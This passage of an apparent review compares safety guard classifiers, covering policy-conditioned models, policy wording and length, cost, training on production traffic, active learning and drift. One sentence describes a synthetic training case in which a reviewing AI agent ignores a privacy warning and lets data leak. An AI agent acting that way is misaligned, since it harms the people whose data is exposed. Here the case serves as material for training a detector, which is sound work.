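| DynaGuard (4B) | DynaBench | 70 | Qwen3 (4B): 23 | Same kind as in training |

CoPE also beat GPT-4o on toxicity (90 to 75) and harassment (73 to 30), and tied with it on self-harm. However, GPT-4o is now an old model. A tool built on GPT-4 also produced most of the labels, and people reviewed cases where its outputs conflicted. The results show that CoPE can apply new versions of a hate speech policy, but not that it could enforce an unrelated policy, such as a bank's rule on investment advice.

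Roblox Guard's result is weaker evidence of adaptability than the paper's title suggests. Training the model without the synthetic examples lowered its F1 on Roblox's policy from 79.6 to 20.3, even though the prompt included the taxonomy. About 31% of the test examples are violations, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of 47. The model therefore seems to have learned Roblox's rules mainly during training. However, the version without synthetic data also failed to give usable answers on another benchmark, so formatting problems may explain part of the drop.

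Liu and colleagues' test comes closest to the problem of a company with unusual rules. Their 1-billion-parameter model matched the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, which scored 83, and beat the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which scored 70. But it was much worse at naming the broken rule, with an F1 of 39 against 53 for Llama Guard 3 and 62 for ShieldGemma. That matters to a company that blocks some violations and sends others to a human reviewer. The method also didn't help Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter general-purpose model, which scored 81 on the financial rules before the training and 80 after it.

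The 8-billion-parameter guard models were also a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues compared five guard models with general-purpose models from the same families, and the general-purpose model did better on the financial rules in four of the five comparisons. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 81, while Llama Guard 3 scored 65. General-purpose models also caught more of the incidents in RealHarm than the guard models did.

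### Do the verdicts follow the text?

A correct verdict doesn't prove that a model used the policy. Most policies forbid threats, so a model that always flags threats will usually be right. In May 2026, Li and colleagues published a more direct test. They took dialogues that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict.

Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. A company that deleted a rule from its policy might therefore find that DynaGuard still enforces it.

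When Li and colleagues deleted every rule from the prompt, all three models labelled almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6. DynaGuard evidently needs some rules before it flags a dialogue, but it is much less sensitive to which rules they are.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training has weakened the model's ability to reason about policies. But the comparison with Qwen3-4B is hard to interpret, because they don't make clear whether the percentages cover all rule-breaking dialogues or only those the model had initially flagged. If they cover all of them, a model gets credit for dialogues it had wrongly called safe from the start. If they cover only flagged dialogues, each model was tested on a different set. Qwen3-4B's set would have been small because, judging by the published scores, it caught at most about 30% of violations, probably the most obvious ones.

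DynaGuard's figure is still low under either reading. In some cases another rule on the list may have forbidden the same dialogue, which would make DynaGuard's verdict correct. Qwen3-4B scored 82% with reasoning, which suggests that such overlaps were uncommon. But DynaGuard was the only specialised model in the test, and Li and colleagues were proposing a competitor to it, so the result doesn't show that all policy-conditioned classifiers behave this way. The test also covers only deleted rules, and a model that keeps enforcing a deleted rule for a while could still be good at applying a new one.

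Their other experiments point to the same weakness. They altered DynaBench by shuffling many of the rule lists and, in 30% of the violating examples, deleting the rules that the example broke. The 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard's F1 fell from 69.9 to 53.2. Their own model, LPG, fell only from 61.3 to 58.8, so the changes didn't make the test much harder for every model. DynaGuard was still clearly better than LPG on the original version.

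The order of the rules shouldn't affect a verdict unless order is part of the policy. On another benchmark, shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. About one in eight of its verdicts depended on the order, compared with one in five for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, so the problem isn't limited to specialised models.

The September 2026 study *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested models on real Bluesky posts, many with images. Llama Guard 4's F1 on randomly chosen posts rose from 14 with its own taxonomy to 24 with Bluesky's policy, but Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it was compared with, scored 44. Shieldstral, which Mistral designed to accept any policy, scored 13, compared with 35 for a general-purpose Mistral model.

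Shieldstral raised too many false alarms. It caught 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of the posts, when human annotators judged only 2.7% of the posts to be violations. A higher threshold, tuned on Bluesky's own posts, might have reduced the false alarms.

### Written instructions or labelled examples?

A company can also convey its policy by showing a model past decisions. The Bluesky study compared the two approaches using general-purpose models.

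The written policy contained short definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically. For the other approach, they gave each model ten typical posts for each label from Bluesky's past decisions, plus ten safe posts. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts that the researchers labelled themselves.

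| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 55% | 67% | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 53% | 67% | 59 |
| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 42% | 67% | 52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 31% | 92% | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written policy | 31% | 58% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 27% | 88% | 42 |
| Bluesky's own system | | 100% | 12% | 22 |

Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations, so catching or missing one more changes recall by almost four points. The small differences in F1 therefore mean little. The larger changes in recall for Gemma and GPT-5.6 are more informative. With examples, both models caught more violations but also raised more false alarms, possibly because the prompt contained about nine violating posts for every safe one, which may have made violations seem common.

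The choice of examples also mattered, and typical posts worked best. When the researchers instead chose the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged too many posts, often as "rude". A moderated post can be a misleading example when it closely resembles an acceptable one.

The comparison slightly favours written instructions because the researchers labelled the test posts by Bluesky's published definitions, while the examples came from Bluesky's moderation system. In a separate sample, the researchers disagreed with about 16% of that system's flags.

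The clearest differences were in speed and cost. Gemma processed about 49 posts a minute with the full written policy and about 10 with examples, because the examples included images. Using examples instead of the written policy cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. These gaps would probably be smaller for text alone.

With only the label definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%.

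A company can combine a written policy with examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including four to six short examples in the policy, some that violate it and some that don't. Llama Guard's best result on OpenAI's data also came from combining descriptions with examples.

### Vague rules

A policy-conditioned classifier can be only as consistent as the policy allows. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a rule against "offensive content about protected groups". A model can apply this rule using general ideas about what is offensive, so its verdicts may not match what the policy's writers intended. A rule that defines the forbidden content and lists the groups makes such mismatches less likely.

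To find unclear wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite each policy in different words with the same meaning, and a labelling tool applied both versions to the same texts. They studied the texts that got different labels and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. A company could use the same procedure on its own policy before deploying a classifier. High agreement would show that the tool applies the policy consistently when it is reworded, but not that the company's staff would apply it the same way.

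CoPE's training method depends on this clarity, so the researchers left out rules about the author's intentions or the truth of a claim. Many products need such rules. Instagram, for example, exempts people who share a hateful post to challenge it, so applying its policy requires judging intent. A retailer's rule against unauthorised refunds depends on its returns policy, which may not be in the conversation.

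OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes priority, and send unclear cases to a person. Even a detailed policy leaves disagreements. In the Bluesky study, Gemma labelled a crude post about Christianity as intolerance, while the Qwen model labelled it as rude. Two of the researchers reviewed a set of such disagreements and often differed on which model had chosen the better label. More precise wording might settle some of these cases, but others require the company to decide what it wants.

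### Long policies

A precise policy takes many words to write. Bluesky's policy, as the researchers assembled it, has about 3,000 words, and Meta's has more than 26,000. OpenAI's early testing suggested that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, although it can give reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens. Meta's full policy is several times longer than that.

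The Bluesky results show that this limit isn't universal, since the general-purpose models did better with thousands of words of policy than with 242. But the models may not have used the whole policy. When the researchers asked Gemma and Qwen to cite the rules behind their verdicts, 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to the test posts, and a model's citations may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

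A company can split a long policy into shorter parts, but OpenAI warns of small but meaningful losses in accuracy when all the parts go in one prompt. Running the classifier separately with each part avoids this, but with ten parts the company would pay for ten runs on every message.

### Speed and cost

Models seem to apply a policy better when they write out their reasoning, but doing so is slow. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B took an average of 0.24 seconds per case without reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it. If each graphics processor handled one message at a time, a service with a million messages a day would need about three of the test's processors without reasoning and 97 with it. Processing messages in batches would reduce both numbers.

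Some classifiers avoid most of this delay. CoPE returns a single token, 0 or 1, in under 0.2 seconds, but gives no explanation. LPG replaces the written reasoning with ten steps of internal computation and then names the broken rule, which takes about 0.75 seconds. Roblox Guard took 0.87 seconds on different hardware. These delays may be acceptable before a chatbot's reply appears, but they add up if the service checks each reply repeatedly as the chatbot writes it.

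OpenAI limits the computing power Safety Reasoner uses by having small, fast classifiers select the content it reviews. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches. OpenAI also runs some checks in the background so that users don't have to wait, and steps in if it detects a violation.

This kind of filter limits what the whole system can catch. If it forwards 90% of violations and the policy-conditioned classifier catches 90% of those, overall recall is 81%. The loss could be much greater for priority policies that the filter's training data didn't cover. For example, OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored Meta's gun prompts little higher than harmless ones. A policy-conditioned classifier placed behind it would not receive most of those prompts, even if its written rule on guns were clear.

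## How much does training on the product's own traffic and formats recover?

A company can improve a weak first filter by training it on messages from its own product. Markov and colleagues ran the clearest controlled test of how much this helps, using OpenAI's production traffic in 2022.

They started with about 90,000 public texts, some from academic datasets and some from web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. They then added 69,000 synthetic examples, and finally 60,000 labelled texts from production. They trained a classifier three times on each version of the data and tested every model on production texts. The table gives the average AUPRC.

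| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic data | Plus production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
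| Average | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The production texts improved every category. Although there were fewer of them than synthetic examples, they raised the average more than three times as much, so the gain didn't come simply from more data.

The experiment doesn't show whether the production texts helped because they resembled the test texts or because annotators had labelled them all under OpenAI's policy, whereas the academic datasets followed other policies. Relabelling the academic texts under OpenAI's policy and training on those would have separated the two effects.

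The scores for rare categories are also rough. The test set had about 5,500 texts, and Markov and colleagues don't say how many were violations. A random sample would contain about five texts on self-harm and one or two hateful threats, too few for a meaningful score. OpenAI may have enriched the test set with likely violations, but then AUPRC would be lower on ordinary traffic. The results could also be inflated, as ToxicChat's could be, if the same prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

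Harassment reached only 0.453 even with production data. It also had the lowest score of the five main categories on OpenAI's public test set, and OpenAI initially left harassment out of the public service while working on improvements. Much of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the category itself rather than from unfamiliar traffic.

The synthetic examples did little for self-harm, perhaps because OpenAI had designed many of them for another problem. They included template sentences about groups and objects, written to stop identity words from triggering the hate category. OpenAI also tried adding a much larger set of machine-written texts, twice the size of its labelled training set, and labelled them according to what it had prompted the model to write. This made the classifier worse. Wrong labels and a lack of variety are both likely reasons. *BARRED* (2026) points out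 that language models tend to produce typical cases unless the developer takes steps to prevent it.

### Choosing which messages to label

People would have to label many randomly sampled texts to find a few rare violations, so OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. The model scored a large random sample of production texts. OpenAI then selected some texts at random, some with high scores in a category, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. It also adjusted the selection so that the largest sources of traffic didn't dominate.

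Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling, starting with 6,000 public examples and running three rounds of training with each. In each round, the latest model scored 500,000 production texts, and the team added about 2,000 of them, with labels, to the training data. The table applies the published rates to 2,000 texts.

| Violations expected in 2,000 texts | Random sampling | Active learning |
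|---|---|---|
| Any category | 69 | 809 |
| Hate | 3 | 62 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 1 | 13 |

Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many violations, depending on the category. It also improved the classifiers in every category, and Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare categories.

Active learning can miss violations that the current model scores near zero. Only the random part of the selection can pick them up, and violations are as rare there as in the traffic itself. For example, OpenAI's endpoint gave Meta's gun prompts low scores, so active learning based on it would select few of them. A company with a new rule also needs some examples before it can start active learning. For self-harm, OpenAI had GPT-3 write examples, with random details such as the narrator's age for variety, and people labelled them.

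Active learning also produces training data in which about 40% of texts are violations, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. The classifier's scores may therefore overstate the probability of a violation in live traffic.

Later work suggests that choosing examples carefully can reduce labelling much further. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) reports that Google cut its training data by a factor of up to 10,000 without losing performance by having experts label only the most confusing cases.

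### Learning from unlabelled traffic

A company usually has plenty of its own messages long before it has labels for them. OpenAI used unlabelled messages in domain adversarial training, which penalises a model for relying on features that reveal where a text came from.

The model has three parts. A feature extractor, f_z, turns a text x into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict the label. A "critic", f_d, uses them to give each text a single score, and training adjusts the critic so that its average score differs as much as possible between public and production texts. The difference is

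L_d = | average of f_d(f_z(x)) over public texts − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over production texts |

If L_c is the ordinary classification loss, the training objective is

minimise over the extractor and classifier: L_c + λ × (maximum of L_d over critics)

Suppose the "#" sign is common in public tweets and rare in production. If the features record it, the critic can separate the two sources and the penalty grows, so the extractor learns to leave it out. OpenAI set λ to 0.01. It also kept the critic's weights within a narrow range, because otherwise the critic could increase L_d just by scaling up its scores.

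Only L_c needs labels, so OpenAI could add 100,000 unlabelled production texts to each of the three training sets. The table shows how much this changed the AUPRC.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic data | Plus production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | +0.032 | +0.019 | −0.004 |
| Hate | +0.074 | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| Violence | +0.039 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| Harassment | +0.111 | +0.030 | +0.029 |
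| Self-harm | +0.218 | +0.210 | +0.011 |
| Sexual content involving minors | +0.167 | −0.002 | +0.025 |
| Hateful threats | +0.250 | +0.007 | +0.003 |
| Graphic violence | +0.288 | +0.414 | +0.090 |
| Average | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

Adversarial training raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 without any production labels. On average, it gave a little under half the improvement of adding both the synthetic examples and the labelled production texts. It also made the synthetic examples redundant, as the average score was 0.53 with or without them.

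Once OpenAI had 60,000 production labels, the method helped much less, and it slightly lowered the scores for hate, violence and sexual content. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't find features that worked very well for both sources. Differences in prevalence may have contributed. If hate is more common in the public data, a feature that detects hate also helps identify the source, so the penalty discourages the model from using it. Zhao and colleagues' trade-off predicts this kind of conflict.

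### Starting from an existing guard model

A company can fine-tune an existing safety classifier instead of training one from scratch. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on 10%, 20%, 50% and all of ToxicChat's training data, and did the same with Llama 2, the general-purpose model that Llama Guard was built on. Llama Guard performed about as well with 20% of the data as Llama 2 did with all of it.

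That 20% is roughly 1,000 messages, of which perhaps 70 are toxic. Training under Meta's policy evidently made it easier for the model to learn ToxicChat's policy. Llama Guard had also already been trained on the answer format, whereas Llama 2 gave no usable answers before fine-tuning. This probably doesn't explain all of Llama Guard's advantage, because a model should learn the format from a few examples, and Llama Guard was still ahead when both models had the same amount of data.

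A product with more unusual rules would probably need more labelled examples. ToxicChat's policy overlaps with Meta's on hate, sex and violence, so much of what Llama Guard had learned still applied. That earlier training would help less with a bank's rule against investment advice.

### Training on longer inputs

Training can also prepare a classifier for formats missing from its original data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a chatbot's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

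A probe trained on short inputs missed 88% of attacks that came with whole code repositories. Adding long inputs to the training data cut the same design's miss rate to 1.3%, but raised its false positive rate on long inputs from zero to 1.2%.

The long inputs made training 22 times as expensive, partly because their data didn't fit in the processors' memory. A different design, trained on short inputs, avoided most of that cost. It scored short stretches of text and kept the highest score, so harmless code couldn't dilute the signal from an attack. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks, with almost the same false positive rate. For this kind of shift, changing how the classifier combines its scores recovered nearly as much as training on the new format.

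The researchers made the long attacks by attaching code to short requests. These inputs test whether a probe can find an openly harmful passage in a long text, but not whether it can recognise harm that depends on several parts of the text together.

### One case in several formats

Pham and colleagues tried a more general way of preparing a guard model, UniGuard, for new formats. They took 1,000 cases from four public datasets, including ToxicChat, and had a language model rewrite them as conversations and as records of one or more AI agents using tools. The rewrites and the original prompts and replies made up more than 8,000 training texts. One case became a record in which a reviewing agent ignores a privacy warning and lets data leak.

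They used these texts to fine-tune Qwen3Guard's smallest version, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Besides the usual classification loss, they used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of different versions of a case. For a text i and another version p of the same case with the same label, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

Here z is a text's representation, a vector scaled to length 1, and zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar two representations are. The sum covers the other texts in the training batch, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when i is much more similar to p than to texts from other cases or with the other label. This discourages the model from sorting texts by format. Another loss reduces overconfidence by comparing the model's confidence in one version with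 how well it does on the others.

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on the three benchmarks they used in their calibration tests. ATBench and PolicyGuardBench contain agent records, and DynaBench contains dialogues. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), before fine-tuning | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
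| Same model, classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 65.1 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 55.5 |

UniGuard's average was 45.12 points higher than that of the original model, Qwen3Guard. Much of this gain is due to Qwen3Guard's poor performance, as it flagged so few of the violations in agent records that almost any training on such records would have helped. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts accounts for about 32 of the 45 points, and the additional training losses account for the other 13. UniGuard beat AgentDoG, the best of the other open models on average, by only 2.8 points, but AgentDoG is nearly seven times its size.

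Even UniGuard's final scores may be modest. If half the cases are violations, flagging every case would give an F1 of 67, about the same as UniGuard's score on ATBench and slightly higher than its score on PolicyGuardBench. UniGuard is probably better than this comparison suggests, because its F1 on ATBench rose to 75 when Pham and colleagues counted only the 73% of cases where it was most confident. Precision and recall would show its performance more clearly.

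The test formats also resembled some of the training data. UniGuard was trained on thousands of agent records, and ATBench contains agent records in a different layout. When Pham and colleagues removed the single-agent records from training, F1 on ATBench fell from 66.4 to 62.4, even though the multi-agent records remained. This is good evidence that training on agent records helps with other agent records. Removing the conversations changed no score by more than half a point, even on DynaBench, which consists of dialogues, so the experiment is weak evidence that training on conversations helps with conversations.

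Training on new formats also didn't teach the model new content. UniGuard's F1 on ToxicChat was 74.6, the same as before, even though some of its training cases came from that dataset. The model also needed training examples for policies. Adding data based on PolicyGuardBench's training policies raised F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but hardly changed the other two scores.

A language model wrote all the new versions to fit a list of failures, such as choosing an unsafe tool or trusting a tool's output too readily. Real agents will fail in ways that aren't on the list, and their records may be longer and messier. Pham and colleagues don't claim that UniGuard can handle new kinds of harm or new tools. A company could check by labelling a few hundred of its own agents' records and testing UniGuard on them. It could also compare those records with the synthetic versions to see how closely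 they match.

### Privacy and labelling

Training on real traffic means using messages that people may have thought were private. OpenAI masked personal information before selecting texts, got consent from the customers whose data it used, and let them opt out. For privacy and legal reasons, it didn't publish the production texts, so outside researchers can't repeat its experiment.

Masking can also remove the violation. If a children's game deletes phone numbers from its chat logs, a classifier trained on those logs can't learn to detect players swapping numbers. The company could replace each real number with an invented one, but confidential details of a merger would be harder to disguise without changing what the message reveals.

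Labelling also takes time. If each of OpenAI's 60,000 production texts took half a minute, labelling them all once would take 500 hours, not counting audits or second opinions.

The work can also harm the people who do it. TIME reported that workers in Kenya spent months reading and classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI, through the outsourcing company Sama. They earned less than $2 an hour, and the work harmed them. Active learning exposes annotators to more harmful text per hour. At the rates of violations OpenAI found, a batch of 500 texts would contain about 200 violations instead of 17, although annotators would need to read far fewer texts to find the same number. Markov and colleagues write that their annotators spoke to counsellors before starting, had access to mental health support, and could stop at any time.

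### Traffic that keeps changing

A classifier that fits this year's traffic may not fit next year's, so a company may have to pay some of these costs again. Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on newer ones. Updating it with a selection of recent examples raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8%. In a second test, they trained a classifier on Jigsaw comments and tested it on DynaHate, a hate speech dataset that people wrote to expose models' weaknesses. Updating that classifier raised recall from 71.1% to 85.2%.

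The selection favoured toxic texts the model was likely to miss, especially attacks on identity groups, along with harmless texts it was likely to flag and texts it was unsure about. This worked better than a random, balanced selection. But the researchers could identify likely misses only because they already had labels for all the recent texts. A live service would have to label many messages first or rely on rougher signals, such as user reports.

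To reduce the number of labels needed, Sandoval and Topcu left the classifier unchanged and added a small corrector. The corrector uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate whether each verdict is wrong under the company's policy, and reverses the verdicts that probably are. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it caught 29% to 81% of the violations the classifier had missed. In three of the six combinations, the system also blocked a larger share of safe texts.

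They then simulated changing traffic by gradually adding examples of one new harm at a time to recorded exchanges. In 79 of 100 trials, updating the corrector was enough to keep recall and the false positive rate within 5 points of their earlier levels. This took a median of 600 labels. But the update improved recall in only 44 of those 79 trials, and the median change was 1.4 points. So in many cases, the labels were mostly useful for confirming that the system was still good enough.

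In one of the trials where updating the corrector failed, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier itself on 480 examples in five separate runs. Recall rose by about 6 points on average, but in four of the runs the classifier blocked too many safe texts to meet the original standard. All five runs met it after the researchers refitted the corrector with 300 more labels.

Retrieval lets a company respond to new kinds of violation without retraining. A language model receives past decisions on similar content along with each new item, so the company can add examples of a new violation to the collection and use them immediately. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* that this let Google enforce rules against new kinds of violation in ads within days. Retrieval can also cause false alarms, as similar examples did in the Bluesky study, so the collection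 would also need to include similar posts that the company's rules allow.
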